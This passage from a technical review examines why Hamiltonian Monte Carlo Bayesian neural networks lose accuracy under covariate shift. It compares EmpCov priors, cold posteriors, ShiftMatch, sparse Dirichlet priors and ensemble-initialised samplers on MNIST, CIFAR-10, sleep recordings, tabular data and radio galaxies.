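### When the misleading pixels vary

EmpCov assumes that directions with high variance are useful and directions with low variance are not. Shift-MNIST reverses this. The ten planted pixels reveal the label in every training image, so they vary a great deal, but they are worthless at test time. Izmailov and colleagues found that EmpCov did not help:

| Network and score | Single MAP network | Deep ensemble | HMC, Gaussian prior | HMC, EmpCov prior |
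|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, accuracy | 88.7% | 88.7% | 90.8% | 87.0% |
| Fully connected, log-likelihood | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.60 | −1.15 |
| Convolutional, accuracy | 48.6% | 73.0% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| Convolutional, log-likelihood | −2.21 | −1.04 | −1.33 | −1.45 |

Their explanation is that the largest principal components of the training images involve the planted pixels, so EmpCov allows larger weights on these pixels. When the clue disappears at test time, such a network's predictions change more. The fully connected results fit this account, since accuracy falls by almost four points and the log-likelihood is much worse. In the convolutional network, the two priors give almost the same accuracy, perhaps because a filter applies the same weights everywhere and cannot single out ten particular pixels.

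EmpCov therefore relies on corruptions adding variation where the training images had none. This is likely with noise but unlikely with a misleading clue.

### Cooling the posterior

The first HMC experiments on corrupted MNIST digits suggested a different repair. A cold posterior raises the whole numerator of Bayes' rule to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

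At $T = 1$ and noise of standard deviation 3, a single HMC sample classified about 20% of the digits correctly, compared with nearly 60% for a conventionally trained network. Changing the width of the prior did not close this gap, but at $T = 0.001$ HMC performed about as well as conventional training.

This result is consistent with the rival explanation that individual samples fit the training data too loosely and that averaging them cannot make up for the poor fit on noisy images.

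If the training loss is roughly quadratic around a solution, sampling at temperature $T$ raises the total loss of a typical sample by about $T/2$ for each direction that the data determine well. With 10,000 such directions, the extra loss at $T = 1$ is about 5,000, or 0.083 for each of 60,000 training images. At $T = 0.001$ the total is only about 5, which is negligible.

But cooling also shrinks the free weights. Under a Gaussian prior with variance $\alpha^2$, a free weight in the cold posterior has variance $T\alpha^2$. The table shows both effects for $\alpha = 0.1$, again with noise of standard deviation 3 on 100 black pixels.

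| Temperature T | Extra training loss per well-determined direction | Standard deviation of a free weight | Disturbance to a first-layer unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.09 |

Both explanations therefore predict that a cold posterior will be robust to noise, so the experiment cannot distinguish them. The 20% accuracy of single samples cannot distinguish them either, since random weights on black pixels would also make each sample inaccurate on noisy digits. Cooling only the likelihood would be a better test, because the samples would fit the training data more closely while the weights that the data do not constrain would keep the full width of the prior.

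The EmpCov results favour the explanation that the free weights make the BNN less robust. That prior improved robustness at $T = 1$, even though the samples still fit the training data less closely than a trained network does. The experiment that added noise only to selected principal components also supports this explanation, because the BNN was no more fragile than the MAP network along the directions that the data determine.

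Izmailov and colleagues later tested cold posteriors on the full set of corruptions and found that they helped mostly with noise. On MNIST, temperatures of 0.01 and 0.001 greatly improved accuracy under some kinds of noise but made little difference elsewhere. In the main comparison, at $T = 0.01$, accuracy fell on brightness and stripes, and the average over all corruptions barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the cold posterior again helped with noise, but it helped only marginally overall and clearly reduced accuracy on clean images.

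The weak result on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to the choice of priors. The cold posterior there had a prior variance of 1/3, while the ordinary BNN had 1/100. At $T = 0.01$, a free weight in the cold posterior has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01/3} \approx 0.058$, which is still 58% of the 0.1 in the ordinary one. A fairer test would have used the same prior for both.

The loss of accuracy on brightened MNIST digits is harder to explain. A very cold posterior should behave like the MAP solution, and the fully connected MAP network did far better than HMC on these digits. Perhaps the cold chains did not reach solutions like those that SGD finds. Limited numerical precision may also have contributed. In the earlier experiments on film reviews, sampling at low temperatures required double-precision arithmetic, which TPUs do not support, and the follow-up ran all its MNIST experiments on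 TPUs. Nobody has shown that the limited precision affected the results.

Cold posteriors also caused a dispute about clean data. Wenzel and colleagues had found that BNNs at $T = 1$ were worse than a single SGD network, whereas full-batch HMC did well at that temperature. On the film reviews, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy of all the temperatures tested. Rerunning Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 showed that data augmentation was the main cause of the difference. With augmentation, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6%, but without it, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.8%. Augmentation effectively gives the network more data than the likelihood accounts for, so some cooling is reasonable. According to Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Fortuin and colleagues later argued that augmentation does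 not explain the cold posterior effect in every architecture, and Marek and colleagues attributed the effect to a misspecified model that underfits. These arguments do not change the result for HMC without augmentation, where cooling is unnecessary on clean images and helps mainly with noise.

### Correcting the statistics of the test images

ShiftMatch, the method of Wang and Aitchison that matches the statistics of a test batch to those of the training images, leaves the weights alone. At each layer it replaces the batch's features $H_{\text{test}}$, with one row per image, by

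$$\tilde H_{\text{test}}\; C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\; C_{\text{train}}^{1/2} + M_{\text{train}}$$

Here $\tilde H_{\text{test}}$ is $H_{\text{test}}$ minus its mean, the two matrices $C$ are the covariances of the test and training features, and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the training mean. Suppose a single feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 on the training images, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on a corrupted batch. A value of 7 in that batch is one standard deviation above the batch mean, so ShiftMatch changes it to 2, which is one standard deviation above the training mean.

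The transformation leaves the training images unchanged, so the likelihood of the training data and the posterior also stay the same. This allowed Wang and Aitchison to reuse the published HMC samples of the ResNet-20 instead of spending weeks on new ones. EmpCov changes the prior and so needs a new HMC run, which is one reason its tests used only small networks.

Full covariance matrices would be too large for a convolutional network. A layer with 16 channels of 32 by 32 values has 16,384 features, so its covariance matrix would have about 268 million entries. ShiftMatch instead treats each channel separately and uses one matrix for correlations along the height and another for the width, a total of 32,768 entries. A version with a full spatial matrix for each channel did worse, presumably because those matrices were harder to estimate accurately.

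The table gives the percentage-point gains in accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The last column is for a simpler correction that matches only the mean and variance of each channel.

| Method | ShiftMatch, intensity 1 | ShiftMatch, intensity 3 | ShiftMatch, intensity 5 | Mean and variance only, intensity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single SGD network | 2.8 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.8 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 10.6 |
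| HMC | 5.2 | 12.8 | 24.6 | 21.9 |

With ShiftMatch, HMC and the ensemble performed very similarly. The correction therefore removed almost all of HMC's disadvantage, which must have been about 12 points at the highest intensity.

This shows that the published HMC samples contain networks good enough to match an ensemble when their features stay within the training range. It is weaker evidence for the theory of linear dependences, because the simpler correction achieved 89% of HMC's gain while ignoring correlations between positions. That correction can suppress a channel that was constant in training, but it cannot restore a broken dependence between two features that both varied. Much of HMC's trouble on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from features whose average or scale has changed.

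The comparison with other methods is also unequal, because ShiftMatch has the advantage of a batch of test images with similar corruption. It needs that batch, whereas EmpCov and a plain ensemble can classify one image at a time. When half of each batch was clean, ShiftMatch still raised accuracy for all three methods, but by less. ShiftMatch needs training images too, but this is less of an obstacle, because statistics from 2,000 newly collected images of the same kind worked nearly as well as those from the original training set.

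On MNIST-C, applying ShiftMatch to the convolutional HMC samples with the usual Gaussian prior gave better results on average than EmpCov. ShiftMatch did poorly on digits that had been moved within the image, because matching means and covariances does not move a digit back into place. Wang and Aitchison also checked whether ShiftMatch makes unfamiliar images look so normal that the BNN can no longer detect them, and found that it did not. The detection score for house numbers rose from 0.874 to 0.920, and the score for CIFAR-100 hardly changed.

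They also retrained the single ResNet-20 with five random seeds, using the original code. Its average accuracy was lower than the published figure, which they believe came from one seed. HMC may therefore trail a typical single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by less than it does in the original benchmark. The comparison with the ensemble is more reliable because the ensemble averages 50 networks.

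### Priors that adapt to the test input

EmpCov makes the free weights small before any test image arrives. The prior that Slavutsky and Blei proposed in 2025 depends on the test input $x^*$ as well as the training inputs. For two classes, it is

$$p(w \mid x_{1:n}, x^*) \propto \prod_{x \,\in\, \{x_1,\dots,x_n,\,x^*\}} p(0 \mid x, w)\; p(1 \mid x, w)$$

Each factor is largest when the network gives both classes a probability of 50%, so the prior favours weights that produce predictions close to 50% for every input. The labels pull the predictions away from 50% at the training inputs, but the test input has no label to do the same.

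For a dead pixel, the consequence is easy to derive in logistic regression. Let the test image have value $c$ at that pixel, and let $r$ be the log-odds from the rest of the image. The total log-odds are $a = r + c\,w_d$, and the posterior of the free weight $w_d$, given the other weights, is proportional to

$$\sigma(a)\,\big(1-\sigma(a)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

This is symmetric around $a = 0$ for any $r$, so the averaged prediction is exactly 50%. A single lit pixel in the corner would cancel all the evidence from the digit. That is sensible if the pixel might matter a great deal, but wrong for a corruption, which leaves the label unchanged.

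VIDS, the practical method, may not behave this way, because it puts a distribution only on the last layer, which works on learned features, and approximates the posterior with independent Gaussians. To prepare for unknown shifts, it trains on many small random subsets of the training data, some of which differ by chance from the full set. On three CIFAR-10-C corruptions, VIDS was more accurate than three methods that base their uncertainty on distance from the training data.

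That result is little evidence about HMC or ensembles, since the comparison included neither. Also, 10% of the 5,000 training images already had the corruption in question. Even 500 such images would constrain many weights that clean images leave free, which makes this problem easier than the one on which HMC failed.

### Priors that favour sparse networks

Arnstad and colleagues take a different approach, using a prior that encourages each unit to rely on few inputs. The weight from input $k$ to unit $j$ has the distribution

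$$w_{jk} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \tau^2\lambda_j^2\,\xi_{jk}), \qquad \sum_k \xi_{jk} = 1$$

where $\tau$ sets the scale for the whole layer and $\lambda_j$ the scale for one unit. The shares $\xi_{jk}$ divide the unit's variance among its inputs and follow a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1. It can favour very unequal shares, so that a few weights receive most of the variance.

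The proof about dead pixels assumes that the dead weight is independent of the other weights under the prior. This construction doesn't satisfy that assumption, because all the weights into a unit share a fixed total variance. The training data can therefore shrink a dead weight even though it has no effect on any training prediction. For example, suppose a unit has one live and one dead input, a total variance of 1, and a prior under which every split is equally likely. The dead weight's expected variance is then 0.5. If the data show that the live weight is 2, the live input probably has the larger share of the variance, and the dead weight's expected variance falls to 0.21.

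When the unit's total variance is unknown, a large live weight also suggests that the total is large, which can reverse the effect. Arnstad and colleagues calculate that two weights' variances are negatively correlated under the prior only if the unit's scale $\lambda_j^2$ is not too variable. Heavy-tailed scales tend to make the correlation positive. A sparse prior could therefore make dead weights either smaller or larger, depending on its settings.

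In a linear regression with ten inputs, five of them irrelevant, these priors concentrated the weight on an irrelevant input more tightly around zero than the regularised horseshoe, an established sparse prior. Arnstad and colleagues also report robustness to adversarial attacks, which are small input changes chosen to mislead the network. That is encouraging, but these attacks differ from noise or fog, and the networks had a single hidden layer of 16 units. A direct test would be to run HMC with such a prior on the fully connected MNIST network and measure the weights on the black pixels.

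## Comparisons with cheaper samplers on other data

The evidence that a more accurate posterior approximation can be less robust comes mainly from MNIST and CIFAR-10. A proper test on other data would need samples close to the exact posterior, an ensemble trained on the same data, and accuracy measurements on shifted inputs. None of the later studies described here meets all three requirements on new data. Most use methods that explore only the region near one or more trained networks. If such a method performs well under shift, that does not contradict the HMC result, because the method may never reach the large weights, unconstrained by the training data, that make HMC fragile.

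### Scoring sleep in mice and rats

Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) compared nine approximate methods in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. The networks used electrical recordings to classify rodents as awake, in REM sleep or in non-REM sleep. The training data were 169 day-long recordings of ordinary laboratory mice, or about 3.65 million four-second windows. The shifted data were 50 recordings from five other groups, which included mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories, and rats. Equipment and scoring habits also differed between groups.

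The main metric, macro F1, is the average of three scores, one for each sleep stage, that penalise both missed and false detections. The table shows it in percent for two architectures, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU.

| Method | U-Sleep, familiar mice | U-Sleep, shifted groups | CNN-GRU, familiar mice | CNN-GRU, shifted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single MAP network | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 90.5 | 79.6 | 90.8 | 77.4 |
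| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | 91.8 | 78.8 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 | 78.9 |

Under shift, SGLD, the only method here designed to sample from the posterior, scored higher than the single network and lower than the ensemble with both architectures. Its lead over the single network is uncertain because that network's score has a margin of error of 4.4 points for U-Sleep and 3.2 for CNN-GRU. None of these results resembles HMC's collapse on some corrupted images.

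These results are weak evidence about the exact posterior. The SGLD runs started at the MAP solution, used minibatches and had no accept-or-reject step. HMC is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but SGLD's detection score for shifted recordings was 0.78 with U-Sleep and 0.76 with CNN-GRU, against 0.81 for the ensemble with both. SGLD's samples may have disagreed less than HMC samples would. The data may also pose less risk to the exact posterior than MNIST does. Millions of windows of noisy electrical signals probably leave few input directions unused, so even the exact posterior might have few free weights in the first layer.

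Mean-field variational inference behaved partly as it had on MNIST. With both architectures, its log-likelihood was worse than the single network's on familiar mice but better on the shifted groups.

### How chains started from trained networks work

A chain that starts from random weights can spend most of its time moving toward weights that fit the data. Several recent methods avoid this by training an ensemble first and then starting one chain from each member. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) introduced one such method, MILE, which Arvanitis, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026) implemented in *bde*, a Python package for tabular data. Training finds several different regions that fit well, and the chains then explore each region locally. The prediction averages over the samples from all the chains. If each chain contributes the same number of samples, every region counts equally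 regardless of its posterior mass, as in an ordinary ensemble.

MILE's sampler is related to HMC and keeps the total energy fixed. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) adapts it to minibatches in a version called pSMILE.

Starting from trained networks could also affect robustness. Weight decay has made the free weights of each ensemble member small, and the chain needs time to spread them out again. The SGLD update for a free weight makes this easy to calculate. If the weight starts at zero and the step size is $\epsilon$, its variance after $t$ steps is approximately

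$$\alpha^2\left(1 - e^{-\epsilon t/\alpha^2}\right)$$

The same formula holds for a weight that the data determine, with the weight's much smaller posterior variance in place of $\alpha^2$, so it reaches its full spread far sooner. The table uses an illustrative step size of $10^{-8}$ and a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The determined weight has a posterior standard deviation of 0.004, as in the earlier regression example with 60,000 observations. The last column again assumes noise of standard deviation 3 on 100 black pixels.

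| Steps | Spread of a determined weight, share of its final value | Spread of a free weight, share of its final value | Disturbance to a first-layer unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67% | 3% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 31% | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 80% | 2.4 |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 3.0 |

After 10,000 steps, the chain would appear to have converged. The determined weights would have spread out fully, and checks on predictions for the training data could not detect that the free weights are still small, because the free weights don't affect those predictions. Such a chain could improve predictions on ordinary data while keeping most of the ensemble's protection against noise, which a much longer chain would lose.

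Whether starting from a trained network keeps the free weights small depends on the sampler. Full-batch HMC with the trajectory length that Izmailov and colleagues chose would not keep them small, because it redraws every free weight in a single iteration.

None of the studies described here measured the free weights in chains started from trained networks, so the protection remains a prediction. Testing it on MNIST would take little compute. One could run such chains for different lengths, project the weights onto the lowest principal components, and record accuracy on clean and noisy digits. If the explanation is right, accuracy on noisy digits should fall as the chains get longer, even after accuracy on clean digits has stopped changing.

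### Sampling on top of an ensemble

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka et al., 2026) measured how much these chains add to an ensemble. A prior-data fitted network trains on many synthetic tables. Given a new table of labelled rows, it can predict the labels of further rows without more training. Using one on real data always involves a shift, because real tables differ from synthetic ones. Tables with more than 1,024 rows add a second shift, because none of the training tables were that large.

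The team trained ensembles of eight networks (four for the largest size), ran pSMILE from every member, and tested the results on 30 real data sets. The table gives the percentage improvement in log-likelihood.

| Network size | Ensemble over a single network, 1,000 rows | Sampling over the ensemble, 1,000 rows | Ensemble over a single network, 10,000 rows | Sampling over the ensemble, 10,000 rows |
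|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.10 | 0.27 | 2.65 | 0.35 |
| Small | 2.89 | 0.37 | 2.56 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 2.67 | 0.07 | 2.82 | 0.08 |
| Large | 1.69 | 0.27 | 1.81 | 0.32 |

Most of the benefit came from training separate networks. Sampling added at most 0.42%, but this gain did not shrink on the larger tables. A version of SGHMC gave no reliable gain even after an extensive search over its settings.

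The variational method in the same study behaved more like HMC. Averaging over its samples improved on its mean network by 0.2% to 2.5% at 1,000 rows but did slightly worse at 10,000 rows. None of the declines was statistically significant, so this is at most weak evidence of the 2021 pattern.

These results also provide little evidence about the exact posterior. Hülskamp and colleagues weakened the likelihood because, with unlimited synthetic data, the posterior would otherwise shrink onto the best-fitting weights. They left the prior unchanged, so under complete sampling, any weights that the data did not constrain would still vary as widely as under the prior. But the chains started from trained networks and may have kept those weights small. The synthetic tables may also be varied enough to constrain most of the weights.

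In a separate experiment that came closer to accurate sampling, the team generated labels with small networks whose weights they drew from the prior, then ran 24 chains for each task. The chains predicted slightly better than the prior-data fitted network. Bayesian averaging is optimal in this setting because the prior is correct by construction. The result suggests that the sampler works well on small networks, but the experiment did not test a prior that is wrong about irrelevant inputs.

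### The case for sampling in 2026

*Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues that sampling is now practical for BNNs and that researchers should prefer it to simpler approximations. It reports that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the initial training, while older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. In one small regression task, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match a single chain of 1,000 samples.

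Their evidence from larger networks is also favourable, though some of the differences are small:

- On CIFAR-10, pSMILE reached 91% accuracy with an 11-million-parameter network, against 90% for an ensemble. Its log-likelihood was −0.26 against −0.30.
- With a 22-million-parameter vision transformer on Imagenette, a small set of photographs, both methods reached 77%. The log-likelihood was −0.77 for pSMILE and −0.99 for the ensemble.
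- For the language model Llama 3, researchers sampled 218 million of the 8 billion parameters with SGHMC. The detection score for unfamiliar text rose from 0.80 with ordinary training to 0.95, but the loss on English text worsened from 4.20 to 4.40.

None of these figures measures accuracy under covariate shift. The Llama result resembles HMC on CIFAR-10 in that better detection came with worse predictions elsewhere. But SGHMC is a rough sampler, and the comparison did not include an ensemble.

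Sommer and Rügamer also defend two choices that matter for robustness. They consider the ordinary Gaussian prior suitable, citing recent papers in which BNNs with this prior performed very well, but they do not discuss the evidence that it makes BNNs fragile under covariate shift. They argue that the accept-or-reject step is usually not worth the extra computation in large networks, because poor starting points and too few samples cause larger errors than the step would correct.

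That may be right for ordinary test data. Under covariate shift, however, an error due to the starting point could help, because it may be what keeps the free weights small. Making the samplers more thorough could then make them less robust unless the prior changes too. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for large BNNs and aim for a better approximation instead of an exact result. Their argument about computation is persuasive, although predictions from a sampled BNN can still require up to 1,000 times as much as those from one network.

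### Adding local spread to ensembles

In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues examined whether adding the local structure around each network improves an ensemble. They trained 30 networks for each combination of architecture and data set, using data sets of photographs, short film reviews and molecules. They then replaced each network with a distribution centred on or near it. The methods for constructing this distribution included SWAG and the last-layer Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the final layer's weights using the curvature of the loss and leaves all other weights fixed.

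Sampling weights around each trained solution helped a single network but hurt large ensembles. Among five methods ranked by log-likelihood on ordinary test data, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 for a single network, while plain MAP training had 4.6. With 20 networks, the plain MAP ensemble ranked best at 2.2, and SWAG fell to 3.1. Performance levelled off by 200 samples.

The team also shrank the local distributions around the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In every case but one, a narrower distribution gave a better log-likelihood than the original, possibly because they had tuned each network's distribution separately. Averaging lowers confidence, so an ensemble whose members each have suitable confidence can be underconfident.

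The networks with local spread were better at detecting unfamiliar data, but this was their only advantage on it, and it was very small for ensembles of 10 or more. Jordahn and colleagues did not measure accuracy on corrupted images, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts HMC's loss of accuracy under shift.

On ordinary data, the ensemble beat the cheaper samplers, the reverse of the HMC study, where the more accurate posterior won. A plausible reason is that the cheaper samplers approximate the posterior crudely. SWAG hardly varies the free weights, and the last-layer method does not vary the input layer, so neither has the property that makes HMC fragile.

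### HMC on radio galaxies

Mohan and Scaife (2024), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification*, used HMC to sample the weights of a network that separates two classes of radio galaxy by shape. The network had about 232,000 weights and was trained on 584 images. They ran two chains of 200,000 iterations each and kept every thousandth sample. The run took 170 hours on two GPUs.

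Each iteration had 50 leapfrog steps of size 0.0001, for a trajectory length of 0.005. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the rule of Izmailov and colleagues would give 0.157, about 31 times as long. One iteration therefore barely changes a free weight. But the correlation with its starting value falls by a factor of $\cos(0.05)$ at each iteration, so after 1,000 iterations it is about

$$\cos(0.05)^{1000} \approx 0.29$$

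Over 200,000 iterations, free weights had ample time to reach the full width of the prior. The study is therefore closer to the 2021 work than the short chains are, although Mohan and Scaife checked convergence only for the last layer's weights, the loss and the accuracy.

On 104 test galaxies from the same survey, HMC had an error of 4.2% with randomly rotated training images and 6.2% without rotation. The error was 7.7% for the ensemble of ten networks and 5.8% for the best single network. Variational inference had the lowest error, at 3.8% to 3.9%. Each misclassified galaxy adds almost one percentage point to the error, so HMC with rotation misclassified three or four fewer galaxies than the ensemble.

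Mohan and Scaife tested covariate shift with 117 galaxies from another telescope. They scored each image by its energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. HMC was the only method whose scores clearly separated these galaxies from the familiar ones. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, where HMC was also better at detecting unfamiliar images. But they reported no accuracy for the 117 galaxies, so it is unknown whether HMC again made more mistakes than the ensemble. That would be easy to calculate from saved samples, because experts had classified the galaxies.

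These findings conflict with the 2021 study on cold posteriors. HMC again needed no cooling, but variational inference predicted well only at very low temperatures, with or without data augmentation. Augmentation therefore cannot be the only reason that some BNNs benefit from cooling.

### Rescoring the published HMC samples

As part of a broader comparison, *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker et al., 2023) compares newly trained ResNet-20 networks with the published HMC samples on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy at several corruption intensities and the total variation from HMC's predictions at the highest intensity.

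| Method | Clean | Intensity 1 | Intensity 3 | Intensity 5 | Total variation from HMC, intensity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 90.3% | 83.4% | 72.4% | 59.2% | 0 |
| Single MAP network | 92.5% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 68.9% | 0.390 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 90.3% | 83.8% | 73.3% | 0.310 |
| MultiSWAG | 94.0% | 90.0% | 83.9% | 72.8% | 0.228 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 87.2% | 77.7% | 62.9% | 0.277 |
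| Mean-field variational inference | 89.8% | 83.9% | 73.5% | 58.4% | 0.353 |

HMC lost 31 points between clean images and the highest intensity, compared with 24 for the single network and 21 for the ensemble. This fits the original result but doesn't independently replicate it, because both studies used the same HMC samples. The comparison is also uneven. HMC trailed even the single network on clean images, whereas in the original study it led by six points. The new networks were probably trained with data augmentation, since the settings for one of the other variational methods include a correction for it.

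MultiSWAG's predictions were much closer to HMC's than the ensemble's were, but it was about as accurate as the ensemble. Most of the difference in closeness was in the predicted probabilities rather than the labels. At the highest intensity, MultiSWAG chose the same label as HMC on 74% of images, and the ensemble did so on 72%. Dropout was also closer to HMC than the ensemble was, but its accuracy was ten points lower than the ensemble's. As in the original benchmarks, closeness to HMC predicted accuracy on corrupted images poorly.

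In the 2021 benchmarks, mean-field variational inference was more accurate than a single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but Seligmann and colleagues found it less accurate at every corruption intensity, by more than ten percentage points at the highest. They used a different training recipe and gave the penalty for distance from the prior a fifth of its usual weight, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Their result still weakens any general claim that mean-field inference protects against corruption.

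### Natural shifts and pre-trained networks

The rest of the Karlsruhe comparison used WILDS, a collection of data sets with shifts from real applications. Seligmann and colleagues left out samplers such as HMC because they require too much computation, so the results cover only rougher approximations. With convolutional networks, combining several separately trained models almost always improved accuracy. On identifying animals in photographs from new camera locations, macro F1 was 28.0% for one network, 31.2% for an ensemble and 33.7% for MultiSWAG. As in the sleep study, adding local spread around each ensemble member sometimes helped under natural shift.

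Language models were an exception. The team fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer, to recognise toxic comments and to predict star ratings from product reviews. Ensembles were no more accurate than single models, probably because all members started from the same pre-trained weights and ended in the same region of weight space. Mean-field variational inference on the last layer was among the most accurate methods on both tasks.

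This shows that an ensemble's advantage can disappear when its members share a starting point, but it does not show that a fuller posterior is more robust. The variational method gave a distribution only to the last layer, so the input layer had no random free weights that shifted text could activate. None of the transformer results described here comes from full-batch HMC.
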